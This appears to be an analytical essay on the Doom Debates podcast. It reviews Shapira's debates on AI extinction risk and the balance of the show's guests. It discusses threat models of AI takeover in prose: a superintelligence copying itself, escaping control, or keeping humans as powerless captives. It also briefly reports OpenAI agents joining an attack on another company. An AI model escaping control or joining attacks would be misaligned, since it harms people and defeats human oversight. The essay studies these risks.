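The usual reply to a long chain of steps is that there may be several routes to doom. Rival governments might use aligned superintelligences against each other. Or people might slowly lose their economic power to machines without any sudden takeover, a possibility that Shapira says he has taken more seriously since the researcher David Duvenaud came on the show. If the main route has a 43% chance and another would cause doom in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total chance of doom is about 54%. It is fair to count these other routes, but a doomer can invent them as easily as a sceptic can invent extra steps, so each new route needs its own evidence.

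Shapira told Robins that the train's stops aren't independent and that a realistic model would have something like 11,000 of them, densely connected. He doesn't seem to have reached his own 50% by multiplying the odds at each stop. He told Brodski that he would raise it to about 75% if he knew that superintelligence was coming, and that most of his hope is that it won't arrive, perhaps because governments pause AI. Together, the two figures imply roughly a two-in-three chance that superintelligence gets built.

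### Reactions, callers and flags

In a reaction episode, Shapira plays or reads out statements by someone who isn't there, and answers them as he goes. In October 2024 he spent 73 minutes responding to an interview with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a "normal technology" like the internet. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025), he responded to a talk by Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of Oxide Computer, and completely disagreed with his argument that building things in the physical world depends more on teamwork and character than on intelligence.

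He says that such episodes make the contest "more of a fair fight". They correct one imbalance but create another, since Shapira chooses where to pause and the other person can't object if he misunderstands them. The debate works better when the person he is criticising comes on the show. On 18 September 2024 Shapira criticised Duggar and his co-host over whether a new OpenAI model could reason, and by 8 October Duggar was on the show to defend himself. According to the chapter list in My Podcast Data, Shapira conceded a point about twenty minutes in. He is much less likely to do that when responding to a recording.

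Listeners choose the topics on the live call-in shows, which run for two hours or more. Callers have asked about anything from cyberattacks to how to lower P(doom). In his livestream of 22 May 2026, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira mixed calls with the week's news and had a soundboard for effects. He also tries to get opponents to debate each other on his show. When he sees two people arguing on X, he joins the thread and invites them.

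Doom Debates used its most unusual format so far on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley that it also sponsored. Shapira borrowed the format from Surrounded, a Jubilee series in which one person sits in a circle of opponents and debates them in turn. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first superintelligences, and that the outcome will be deadly even if they do. Challengers lined up and came forward one at a time. Everyone in the audience had a flag, and when half the flags were up, the producer called the next challenger.

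Most of the challengers on the first two claims got between two and five minutes. This kept the pace quick, and Shapira had to deal with objections he hadn't prepared for. One man, Federico, argued that warnings like Shapira's would make researchers more careful and so slow AI down. Shapira answered that this assumed humanity was sane. But the flags could also end an exchange at the wrong moment. Ishan had just repeated his objection about murderous goals, which seemed to be the crux, and Shapira was only a sentence or two into his answer when the producer moved on because of the audience's vote. It was also unclear what a raised flag meant. Shapira told the challengers not to take it personally, since some people might be tired of his side of the exchange.

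### The song, the fire and the missing mood

Shapira puts a lot of effort into showmanship. Robots sing a theme song whose words are more or less "What's your P(doom)?" He has dressed up as a policeman called the Logic Cop to catch flaws in people's reasoning. A fire burns behind him in the studio, next to a Doom Dog figurine, based loosely on the cartoon dog who sits in a burning room and says everything is fine.

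Part of the reason is that Shapira wants people to keep watching, and he thinks those who know the most about AI risk are often painfully bad at communicating it. He also complains of a "missing mood", arguing that anyone who really believes everybody may be dead within a few years ought to show it. He would like others in AI media to be "yelling and screaming" about the risk, but hears them discuss it like any other technology story. In early 2026, when he and Harlan Stewart of MIRI reacted to an essay on AI's dangers by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the first thing they discussed about it was the missing mood.

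The complaint is odd given that Shapira's own show has singing robots. Some people who take the risk seriously think that asking for a P(doom) trivializes the subject, and others use the phrase to mock doomers. Shapira knows this and made it the show's slogan anyway. He also doesn't seem frightened on air. He told Destiny that he loves technology, isn't depressed, and wakes up feeling that it is another good day in the industry. The fire gives the show some of the alarm that he says he doesn't feel instinctively, but the jokes make it easier for a casual viewer to treat it all as entertainment.

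John Sherman is just as blunt about the danger but, according to Shapira, is "not really the debater type" and so lets guests get away with bad opinions. There is some truth in this. Sherman and Elena Schlossberg, the campaigner against data centres, could agree on slowing down even though they feared different things. Shapira would probably have spent the next hour on the difference, which would have lost him some of Sherman's audience. He accepts that his taste for technical detail makes Doom Debates "a little bit niche".

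## What happens when sceptics and accelerationists argue back?

Shapira's interest in detail is most useful with guests who already know the argument for doom and reject it. The economist Robin Hanson had publicly rejected it since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued about "foom", the idea that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. On Doom Debates in mid-2024, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%, while Shapira put it at about 50%. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira called Hanson's view "shockingly different" from his own.

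### Would it happen suddenly?

In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the edited transcript that Shapira published that July, Hanson argues from the history of growth, which he says stays fairly steady for long stretches and has sped up only a few times. He thinks this depends less on invention than on how inventions spread from one group to another, so no small part of the world can grow much faster than the rest for long. He does expect another jump, after which, according to Shapira, the world economy would double every two months instead of every fifteen years. But Hanson expects the whole world to speed up together over several years, with people able to see it happening.

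He wants them to watch jobs, and to look more closely if AI starts taking over tasks at a clearly faster rate and the companies that supply it start earning accordingly. He thought people might well still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

Shapira would rather focus on a single ability, picking the actions that bring about a chosen outcome, which he calls optimisation power. He thinks people got a great deal of it from fairly small changes to an ape's brain. Evolution kept enlarging the human head until childbirth became dangerous, so an even bigger brain would presumably have helped too, and childbirth doesn't limit the size of a computer.

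Hanson credited culture rather than brains with making the difference. By culture he means the ability to notice what others do, work out which parts are worth copying, and copy them. A brain a quarter of the size might have been enough for that. When Shapira asked why brains had then kept evolving to be bigger, Hanson suggested that it helped to be clever about one's social situation, though that cleverness sounds a lot like intelligence.

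Shapira thought of one of his best replies to Hanson after their debate, and gave it in a commentary that took him five hours and covers the 30% of the debate he found most substantial. He argued that if growth depends mostly on how fast innovations spread, a superintelligence in one data centre almost removes that limit, because one part of it can pass what it has learned to another in under a millisecond. Hanson doesn't get to answer in the commentary, but he might have said that much useful knowledge still has to come from laboratories, factories and customers.

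Shapira names two cruxes. The first is whether a single mind can become vastly better than people at reaching goals, or whether that sort of power only builds up across a whole economy. The second is whether economic figures would give enough warning. Shapira compares us to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which had a few decades to respond to a threat but would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to adapt genetically. Hanson had already given a good answer in the debate, where he pointed out that other species were very bad at monitoring threats and coordinating. People can respond by passing laws, which is faster than evolving.

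The second crux is also hard to test. The notes to Shapira's joint episode with another podcast mention that one of his unemployment forecasts failed. If AI improves for years before many people lose their jobs, Hanson can take the employment figures as evidence that there is no emergency, while Shapira can conclude that employment is a poor warning sign.

Hanson puts the risk below 1% by listing seven things that would all have to happen, including a weak system becoming very strong, people failing to stop it, and no rival AI being able to get in its way. If each had a 50% chance and they were all independent, the chance of all seven would be about 0.8%. Shapira called this a known trick. Hanson replied that Shapira should then name the underlying event that would make the seven happen together.

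That was a fair request, and the commentary partly meets it. Shapira argues that if an AI has improved by several orders of magnitude and has the wrong goals, monitoring has probably already failed somewhere. If three of the seven claims stay at 50% and the other four rise to 90% once those three are true, the combined probability is about 8%, ten times Hanson's figure but still far below 50%.

Hanson also kept asking how the disaster would unfold. Shapira described an AI that gives a business owner a script to run, after which nobody can stop it. Hanson replied that businesses already take advice from consultants, some of it bad, and that everyone else would have AIs protecting them. Corporations can already outthink any single customer, he said, and competition keeps them in check. Shapira answers in the commentary that he means an AI that can copy itself a billion times, with each copy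 better than the best human at everything: "We're not dealing with Walmart here." But he is assuming the gap in ability that Hanson doubted, and he doesn't explain here how one AI would get so far ahead of its rivals.

By 2026 Shapira put the chance of foom at only 10% but kept his P(doom) at 50%. The two estimates are consistent, because he had written in 2024 that a takeover lasting years or even decades would still be fast enough to doom us. Most of his worry therefore doesn't depend on foom, so Hanson could be right about how suddenly AI will advance and still not have answered him.

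### Does a number like P(doom) mean anything?

Unlike Hanson, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, refused to give a number, although both know the relevant mathematics. Masrani did his doctorate in a machine-learning laboratory that used Bayesian methods, and Chugg was working on one in statistics. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, the transcript of their 2024 debate with Shapira, Masrani says he has a principle against putting numbers on his beliefs, though he would put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. When Shapira asked whether he thought the chance of human extinction in the next century was more than one in a million, Masrani replied that "numbers are meaningless."

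Chugg is happy to put a probability on an asteroid impact, because astronomers can count asteroids and work out their paths. But nobody has a comparable record or a good statistical model for nuclear war or superintelligence, so he thinks any figure for those is a gut feeling.

Their main target was *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord reaches this figure by combining estimates for separate dangers, including one in ten for AI and far smaller numbers for volcanoes and asteroids. Masrani said the volcano estimate comes from counting eruptions in the geological record, while the AI estimate is made up. He considers it misleading to compare them or to use the word "probability" for both.

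Chugg asked Shapira to imagine that he put the chance of nuclear war at one in ten and an expert put it at one in fifty. They would discuss which countries were mobilising, what weapons they had and what their leaders wanted, and one of them might change the other's mind. The Bayesian would then want to write down a new number, but Chugg didn't see what that would add.

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it using Bayes' theorem:

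P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is new evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some disaster is coming, and then you see evidence that is twice as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Your odds go from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which is about 18%. Everyone in the debate would accept that calculation, but for an unprecedented event, neither the 10% nor the "twice as likely" comes from counting past cases.

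Masrani and Chugg follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. Chugg gave the example of engineers who rely on general relativity to keep a satellite on course, even though physicists know the theory fails at very small scales. The engineers don't use a weighted average of every theory in physics. Shapira replied that he only needs to be confident in the predictions that matter for the satellite, so he can leave the deeper conflict between theories unresolved. He also admitted he doesn't consult thousands of hypotheses before opening the fridge. He claims only that whatever his brain does works to the extent that it resembles Bayesian reasoning.

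His better reply was that a probability describes what somebody knows, so the world itself doesn't have to be random, and all three were happy to treat it as deterministic. He asked whether humanity's next century felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, and Masrani said solid. He then asked whether Masrani would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani said no. So Masrani does have stronger and weaker expectations about events with no data behind them, and he changes them when the evidence changes. He even accepts a scale from one to ten, but he doesn't want anyone to call the answer a probability, because people will then compare it with figures that come from counting.

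Shapira said he couldn't tell whether the chance of nuclear war this century was 1% or 90%, but he was confident it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid impact. His comparison seems hard to deny, and it involves the two kinds of risk that Masrani wanted to keep apart.

The argument then turned to prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Shapira said that on one of them, Manifold, about 68% of the things that traders had given a 70% chance happened. Forecasters call such a close match good calibration. Many of the questions were about one-off events with no long statistical record. Masrani replied that, according to one analysis, the calibration was good only for questions less than five years ahead, and perhaps less than one year. Shapira thought this was "almost conceding everything". Masrani disagreed, because it's easy to predict that next year will be much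 like this one.

Chugg added that people who bet on these markets usually think they know something that others don't. He doubted that individuals could do as well as the markets. He said a review of research on "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had cut their supposed advantage over experts from 30% to about 10%, and even that wasn't statistically significant. He also said superforecasters had put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at only 15%. Shapira rightly said that one such miss proves little, since 15% of events given a 15% chance should happen.

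Shapira called the calibration data "absolutely a crux" and said he would think less of Bayesianism if he was wrong about it. That data can be checked, but even perfect calibration over one year wouldn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of doom by 2050. Forecasters earn trust by answering many questions, and extinction can't provide a track record like that because it can happen only once. A prediction market wouldn't help much either, because nobody could collect the winnings if humanity went extinct.

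Masrani and Chugg seem right that a P(doom) shouldn't appear next to a volcano estimate as though the two were equally well founded. But refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging the risk, because a government that does nothing about AI is in effect treating that risk as small.

In a blog post that summer, Narayanan, the "normal technology" computer scientist, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor had made the more limited objection that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. In the notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), Shapira dismissed their post as "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". That seems too quick, because an estimate can mean something and still be too unreliable to base a law on. Shapira's willingness to replace his 50% with a range from 10 to 90% rather supports their objection.

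### Have training methods already solved alignment?

Quintin Pope had no objection to probabilities and put doom at 4%. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes him putting "pure AI doom" below 1%, which may be a narrower category. Pope was then a doctoral student there, working on language models, and had read a lot of Yudkowsky but was not convinced. He debated Shapira on Twitter in October 2023, before Doom Debates existed. Shapira published the recording and transcript on the show in March 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved*.

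Pope's case rests on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Pope thought that RLHF, together with training models to imitate people, had probably solved alignment, in roughly the sense that engineers had solved car suspension by the 1960s. A 1960s suspension would do badly in a modern sports car, but engineers knew how to improve suspensions as cars got faster, and he expected alignment methods to keep up with AI in the same way.

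Shapira objected that people can only give useful feedback on things they understand. Anyone can correct a chatbot for praising Hitler, but a person might approve a future model's proposal to put a string of DNA into an organism without understanding it. The organism could then spread and seem harmless, then kill everyone two days later.

Pope replied that Shapira was assuming the model could become brilliant at biology without anyone having the data to tell good biology from bad. He thinks a model's abilities stay close to what it learned from. To write moving poetry, for example, it needs poems that somebody has labelled as moving or not, or it needs to try poems on people and see who cries. People can at least partly understand those labels too, which gives them some control over what the model learns. This is probably his strongest argument, because it implies that the means to supervise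 a dangerous ability grow along with it.

Shapira thought the human record counted against this. He said that a million years ago, an observer with Pope's approach would have noted that beavers build dams and fish swim, and would never have predicted a species that went to the moon. Pope said he wouldn't have made that mistake, because most of what a beaver learns is lost when it dies, so an animal that could pass its learning on was always going to progress much faster. This is close to what Hanson says about culture, and it explains the human leap without implying that AI will make a similar one. Shapira didn't really answer it, saying he was less interested in how today's models develop than in where AI ends up.

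They then debated how far reasoning can take a mind beyond its data. Pope gave the example of Einstein. He agreed that Einstein had done some reasoning of his own, but thought it depended on already knowing a lot about what physical laws tend to look like. Shapira thought those lessons would fit in a pamphlet. He treated this disagreement as the crux, but Pope wondered whether it mattered much for P(doom). He said an AI that was better at going beyond its data would also be better at generalising from the examples of good behaviour that people had given it.

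That is a good point, and it needed more time than it got. Shapira wanted Pope to suppose that somebody had built a general machine for turning any goal into a plan of action, and then to say whether RLHF could align it. Pope found the description too vague and doubted that anyone would build such a thing. They spent so long on whether it could exist that they hardly discussed how to make one safe. (Shapira did note that OpenAI itself didn't expect RLHF to be enough for superintelligence. Pope thought the company hadn't taken enough notice of how well things were going.)

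Some of this quickly became outdated. Pope expected that within five years AI would match the best programmer in every language at once, while being faster and cheaper. In March 2026 Shapira was already claiming that an AI coding tool had raised his own productivity by 700%. AI has also since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to believe that models stay close to the text they were trained on. Pope could still reply that a system's own practice counts as data. Mathematics is one of the few subjects where that practice gives an AI a large supply of reliable feedback, because a computer can check a proof.

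Pope's optimism about alignment has fared worse. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company, which shouldn't have happened if engineers had solved alignment by 2023. But Pope's claim was weaker than "solved" suggests. He told Shapira that current techniques would work well enough on the first superintelligences to avoid the "complete extermination of the human race", though not perfectly.

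Quintin Pope also had to account for people who don't want a safe AI. A reader of his earlier essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, had asked whether his optimism would hold if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad behaviour. In the debate, Pope answered a similar question by saying that power depends on computing resources, so a lone villain would lose to the far larger resources of everybody who preferred to live. Shapira seemed taken aback that anyone could be so hopeful about both alignment and what comes after it. He ended by saying he had "slightly updated", because Pope had made it a little less impossible to imagine a future in which we don't die.

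### Would a smarter AI have a reason to keep people alive?

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also makes videos about the future, accepts much of what Hanson and Pope doubted. He thinks superintelligence is almost here and agrees that it will be able to "toast us all". But he gives a P(doom) of a "bunch of zeros repeating", because he doesn't see why it would want to. He and Shapira first argued about this for more than two hours in *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), which became the show's most popular episode. He had more arguments when he came back in May 2026 for *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*.

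The first was about stupid goals. In a traditional example of doom, an AI told to make some paperclips turns the whole world into them. Israetel thinks a mind clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to see that it was absurd and change its own programming. A thirsty man in an airport customs queue doesn't run past armed guards to a drinking fountain, because he can weigh his thirst against everything else he wants. Shapira agreed that a mind can balance many desires, but said that the balance is itself a kind of goal and that nobody knows what balance a superintelligence would settle on.

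Israetel answered that we know where it will start. Companies train their models to be kind, and he considers the results kinder than any human. Shapira partly agreed, and said he might trust the latest Claude over an average person to make a moral decision. But he expects an AI that can run companies and armies to also contain something closer to a game-playing program, which finds winning moves regardless of right and wrong. Israetel asked why that would cut the AI off from its kindness. Shapira admitted that he hadn't yet made a convincing case, which left a large gap, because his argument needs this step to get from today's polite chatbots to AI that kills people. He later referred viewers to another episode, with the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, for a better account.

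Shapira did better on where morality comes from. Israetel thinks that moral feelings are game theory built into us by evolution, so a mind that understood game theory better would be more moral. Shapira replied that people evolved to be decent because they need each other. Each of us has one body and has to sleep, which is dangerous among enemies. He argued that an AI that can control everything itself doesn't have that dependence. Israetel objected that Stalin had slept soundly enough for years, then noticed that this example supported Shapira's argument.

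Israetel also appealed to comparative advantage, the economists' case for trading with a weaker party. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 tools or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make one tool or one meal. The AI gives up ten tools for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI buys meals from the person for five tools each, both are better off.

Shapira objected that this assumes the AI can't simply kill the person. The AI will do better by taking the land the person lives on if it can put up a machine there worth more than five tools an hour. Israetel said that conquest uses up resources too, which is true, but by then he had agreed that what people could offer an AI would be "very tiny" by 2040. Shapira said that in that case they didn't have much left to argue about.

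The remaining argument was curiosity, which Israetel had relied on in 2025. On this view, an AI in a data centre can't be sure that what people taught it is accurate, so it will want to study the world for itself. Life on Earth is the most complicated thing in the solar system, and killing it off would destroy information. Shapira didn't see why an AI should be that curious. He could also have objected that an AI might keep people alive to study them without leaving them free. His own main scenario includes an AI that keeps people as "powerless zoo animals", which he counts as doom.

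Shapira found it odd that Israetel had so many separate reasons not to worry. Israetel said that was why his estimate of the risk was so low. If each reason had only a 1% chance of being wrong, three of them would all fail one time in a million. That calculation assumes the reasons are independent, but most of his depend on the AI reasoning about its interests much as he does, so several fail together if he is wrong about that. The crux seems to be whether an AI would keep caring about people once it no longer needed them, and neither had much evidence.

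### What if replacement isn't a loss?

Israetel also said that if a superintelligence did decide to get rid of us, it would do so from a deeper morality than ours, and that he'd be curious to hear its reasons. Shapira let this pass. The remark comes close to the question of whether it is good for AI to replace us. That question is in the title of Shapira's debate with lumpenspace, an accelerationist writer, which he released five days before the Israetel rematch.

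The argument for doom concerns what will happen, not whether it would be bad, so it doesn't settle this question. Shapira's definition of doom doesn't either, because it depends on how much of the future's value is lost. Someone who thinks AI successors would live better and richer lives than ours could accept all his predictions and still deny that doom had occurred, even if every human were dead.

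But that person still needs a reason to expect worthwhile successors. If a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, we might die to make room for something that only wants paperclips. So to welcome replacement by whatever AI comes along, you need something like Israetel's belief that greater intelligence brings better morals. Even if he turned out to be right, nobody has asked the people who would be replaced, as Sherman complained on behalf of mothers in 2023.

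Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, came on the show later in May to argue for building it even faster. This is a separate position, which someone can hold because they expect people to be around to enjoy AGI.

### What can a live argument settle?

The show worked best when a guest made a definite claim about cause and effect. Shapira found the hidden assumption in the argument from comparative advantage in only a few minutes, and Israetel immediately gave up most of the argument. Pope answered quickly about beavers because Shapira had asked him a precise question.

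The debates worked less well when guests rejected the terms of the question. Hanson doubted that "intelligence" names one thing that an AI could suddenly have far more of. Pope had similar doubts about Shapira's goal machine, as did Masrani and Chugg about P(doom). Shapira tends to ask such guests to accept the premise for a moment so that they can discuss the rest of the argument. This is reasonable if the premise is only one step in the argument, but these guests disagreed mainly with the premise, and the debate often kept returning to it for an hour.

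Live debate is also a poor way to settle facts. Masrani thought different prediction markets gave different odds on the same election, and Shapira agreed that lasting gaps would count against his own position. Neither could check during the recording, so Masrani asked viewers to post screenshots of four markets in the comments, and Shapira offered to put a graph in the show notes.

At the end of his debate, Hanson suggested that Shapira write a short essay describing the scenario that worried him most, so that an opponent could read it and think about it beforehand. Shapira wrote afterwards that the basic case was simple and that a website, AISafety.info, already answered the usual objections at length. That reply missed Hanson's point, which was that after two hours with Shapira he still wasn't sure what he was supposed to be afraid of.

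Shapira also publishes debates between other people. He moderated one between Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, and the policy writer Dean Ball on whether superintelligence should need a licence. This at least kept the roles of moderator and debater separate. In spring 2026 someone paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira released the debate on his second channel on 5 May and spent part of a livestream that week on the reaction to it. He billed Yudkowsky's opponent only as a "Secret AI Lab Director", which makes it hard for listeners to judge how much weight to give the title.

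## Who is invited, who refuses and who is missing?

A fair number of sceptics and accelerationists come on Doom Debates. Between 14 November 2025 and 2 June 2026, Shapira released 50 episodes. In 26 of them, he talked to named guests or moderated a debate between two guests. The other 24 were livestreams, solo pieces, reactions, older recordings and his own appearances elsewhere. The 26 episodes had 28 different guests, one of whom, the economist Noah Smith, appeared twice.

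The table below uses Shapira's dividing lines. He puts the probability of doom at 50%, and told a group of video makers in February that a figure below 10% made no sense to him. A guest counts as expecting doom at 50% or more, and as a sceptic below 10%. The table sorts guests without a published number by what they are known to have argued. Anyone who wants AI built faster counts as an accelerationist, whatever their number. Guests who changed their minds appear under the view they arrived with.

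| Stance | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Expects doom | 7 | Steven Byrnes, Michael Ellsberg, Jeremy Gillen, Max Harms, Emad Mostaque, Harlan Stewart, Max Tegmark |
| Uncertain, or worried without a clear figure | 8 | Tristan Harris, Justin Helps, Daniel Holz, Zoltan Istvan, David Sirota, Audrey Tang, Ted Tremper, Kevin Zhu |
| Sceptic | 9 | Dean Ball, Michael Timothy Bennett, Steven Bonnell (Destiny), Devin Elliot, Mike Israetel, Michael Levitt, Noah Smith, Moshe Vardi, and the blogger who calculated 2.6% |
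| Accelerationist | 2 | Ben Goertzel, lumpenspace |
| Not placed | 2 | John Alioto, Steven Balik |

Several of these people could go in another row. Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he argued on the show that AI would take our jobs, not kill us. Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, arrived as an optimist. According to Shapira's notes, Levitt admitted that he hadn't thought of the counterarguments and changed his view during the recording. Smith's P(doom) rose tenfold between his two visits. Destiny put his P(doom) at less than 1%, but had no firm opinion to begin with. If all four count as uncertain, only five sceptics are left.

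Alioto and Balik each debated whether doomers are calling for violence, rather than how likely doom is. If both are sceptics, the total could be as high as eleven. Lumpenspace gives humanity a 30% chance of being superseded by superintelligence, but he doesn't count as uncertain because he is, in Shapira's words, "fine with it".

Even with five sceptics, this is not a show on which doomers only talk to each other.

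For Humanity comes closer to that. The AI Risk Network's notes to 32 episodes from late 2024 to 2 May 2026 name 35 guests but rarely give a P(doom), so these guests can only be sorted more roughly. Twenty-one warn about the dangers of advanced AI or work for a group that does. (Two doubtful cases are Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and Tyler Johnston, who wants OpenAI to disclose more about its restructuring.) Another thirteen came mainly to talk about something else, such as data centres, jobs or the death of a former OpenAI researcher.

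The remaining guest was Jad Tarifi, who runs Integral AI and hopes to see trillions of robots with AGI by 2035. He seems to be the only guest who came on to argue that extinction is very unlikely. The journalist Jacob Ward came nearest among the others, because he worries more about people losing the ability to choose for themselves than about extinction. The only conversation billed as a debate, in Brussels, was between two campaigners who disagreed about tactics.

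Sherman does book guests who are less worried about AI than he is. In September 2026 he asked Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news site Axios, whether there was a better than 50% chance that AI would kill him personally. VandeHei said no, according to The AI Risk Network, though he wanted an independent body that could shut down dangerous models. Sherman doesn't promise his audience a debate, so his choice of guests is reasonable. But someone who listened only to these episodes would have little idea that well-informed people reject his conclusion.

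### What do the guests do for a living?

This table sorts the same people by occupation, mostly as the shows introduce them.

| Occupation | Doom Debates | For Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher, engineer or founder | 11 | 6 |
| Writer, streamer, journalist or film-maker | 8 | 5 |
| Politician or policy adviser | 3 | 2 |
| Activist or staff of a campaign group | 2 | 14 |
| Expert in another field | 3 | 2 |
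| Member of the public | 0 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **28** | **35** |

Some of these choices are arguable too. Tegmark campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the table lists him as a researcher because he is also a professor who studies AI. Max Winga is in the activist row because he was a campaigner on his second visit to For Humanity, although he was a safety research engineer on his first.

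Campaigners are the largest group of guests on Sherman's show. He also gives whole episodes to people with no professional connection to AI, including a schoolboy with his mother and teacher. On Doom Debates, members of the public mostly appear as callers or in Shapira's "man on the street" episodes. The challengers he faced in June were attending LessOnline, a conference popular with rationalists, so they were hardly typical members of the public.

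The two tables together show that the guest list on Doom Debates is less balanced than it looks. Five of the seven guests who expect doom work on AI, but only three of the nine sceptics do: Vardi, Bennett and Elliot, a former professional snowboarder who now builds AI software. The other six are an exercise scientist, a streamer, an economist, a philosophy blogger, a policy adviser and a biologist. A regular viewer will therefore often hear the argument that doom is likely from a specialist and the opposing argument from a clever outsider.

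Outsiders can be right, of course, and Smith knows more about wages than an alignment researcher does. But Levitt's change of mind says more about how little he had considered the subject than about whether Shapira's argument would persuade someone who had studied it. (The episode's title calls him a "Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument".)

Part of the imbalance probably comes from where Shapira looks for guests. He told the video makers that he likes to find "hidden talent", such as people on LessWrong, a discussion site closely associated with Yudkowsky, who wouldn't normally do many interviews. This is a good way to bring neglected ideas to a larger audience, but it is also likely to find more well-prepared doomers than well-prepared sceptics.

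### Invitations in public

Ori Nagel, the show's producer, handles most of the outreach to guests. He and Shapira do some of it on X, where they post invitations that look like trading cards, with a photograph of the person and the word "Invited" in giant letters. Each post encourages a hundred people to like it. The idea is that a busy or reluctant person will find a crowd harder to ignore than a private message.

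In February 2026 Shapira said that about 10% of these invitations succeeded and that the rate was climbing. He didn't say how many he had sent or who had declined, and the missing names matter more than the rate. Suppose he invites 100 sceptics, 20 of whom have strong arguments, and one of those 20 accepts along with nine of the other 80. The success rate is 10%, but the sceptics with strong arguments make up only a tenth of the guests, compared with a fifth of the people invited.

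These numbers are invented, and the effect could be the reverse, since people with strong arguments may be more willing to defend them. We can't tell which is happening from an overall acceptance rate.

Shapira sometimes adds a taunt. A leading accelerationist who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos debated him on Twitter in September 2023. When Shapira republished the recording in December 2025, he called it the only time that Jezos had "ever not been too chicken to debate me". This might persuade someone who cares what people on X think, but it could also put off anyone hoping for a fair hearing, and refusing to go on a podcast is not evidence of cowardice.

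### The people he most wants

In the same February talk, Shapira listed the people he hoped to reach: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; the investor Marc Andreessen; David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI; and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Yudkowsky was on the list too, but Shapira had already interviewed him and known him for about twenty years.

None of the other four was a guest in the episodes up to 2 June. That summer's fundraising page doesn't list any of them among its notable guests, and it probably would have included Sam Altman if he had appeared. None of them was a guest in the five episodes from 28 August to 15 September, though Altman was the subject of one and Sacks came up in another.

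Shapira has also invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly. He said the response from both Amodei and Altman was "total radio silence".

Their silence is easy to explain even if they think they could win. Altman can talk for as long as he likes on a friendlier show with a larger audience. On Doom Debates, he would spend an hour or two answering someone who thinks his company may kill everyone, and one bad answer could come up in a congressional hearing. He would gain very little by winning. Shapira more or less accepts this and wants the show to become prominent enough that leaders "actually feel an incentive to come on".

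Industry insiders have taken part when they had some protection or less to lose. Roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, debated Shapira under a pseudonym in December 2024, according to My Podcast Data. Mostaque used to run Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but had moved to a new company by the time he told Shapira that his P(doom) was 50%. The laboratory director who paid to debate Yudkowsky remained anonymous, though Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, spent about twelve minutes of a livestream discussing who it was.

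The people running the largest laboratories have the most to answer for and can most easily refuse an invitation. They also know things about their own models that outsiders don't, so a debate with a blogger can't fully replace a debate with them.

### Are the best sceptics coming?

In October 2024 Shapira listed the people he thought made the strongest arguments against doom: Carl Shulman, Robin Hanson, and Quintin Pope together with his collaborator Nora Belrose. Hanson had already debated him on the show. In the 50 recent episodes, Pope appears only in a recording from 2023, and Shulman and Belrose don't appear.

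The show has featured some of its best opponents, but rarely in recent episodes. The sample lacks guests like Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher about to join Harvard who is relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. Shapira interviewed him in mid-June 2026.

By contrast, three of the five episodes from 28 August to 15 September featured one or both of Adam Khoja and Richard Ren, researchers at the Center for AI Safety. Khoja gave a P(doom) of 40% and Ren 50 to 65%. Shapira noted that Khoja's was "right next to my 50%" and said their real disagreement was over how to get out of danger. These conversations didn't test the case for doom against somebody who rejects it, though they may well have been more informative than another argument with a newcomer. Five episodes are too few to show a trend.

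### Can a reaction episode stand in for the guest?

When guests refuse, Shapira carries on without them. On his fundraising page, he promises independent analysis of people's claims "even if the author of the claims declines our invitation". If he didn't do this, anyone powerful enough to ignore him could also avoid his criticism.

This works when the dispute is about something Shapira can check. In an October 2024 episode, he disputed the investor Ben Horowitz's claim that nuclear proliferation was good. He could do so without Horowitz there, by citing the history of nuclear accidents and near misses, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

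Double crux, the method Shapira tries to use with guests, works less well when he has to guess what someone means. On 28 August 2026 he released an 81-minute response to an interview in which Altman said that the "crazy bad predictions" about AI had not happened. Shapira went through the interview line by line, including a passage in which Altman acknowledged the risk of losing control, and concluded that Altman's reassurances amounted to gaslighting. But Altman was not there to say which predictions he meant or what evidence would make him slow down, and double crux depends on the other person answering such questions.

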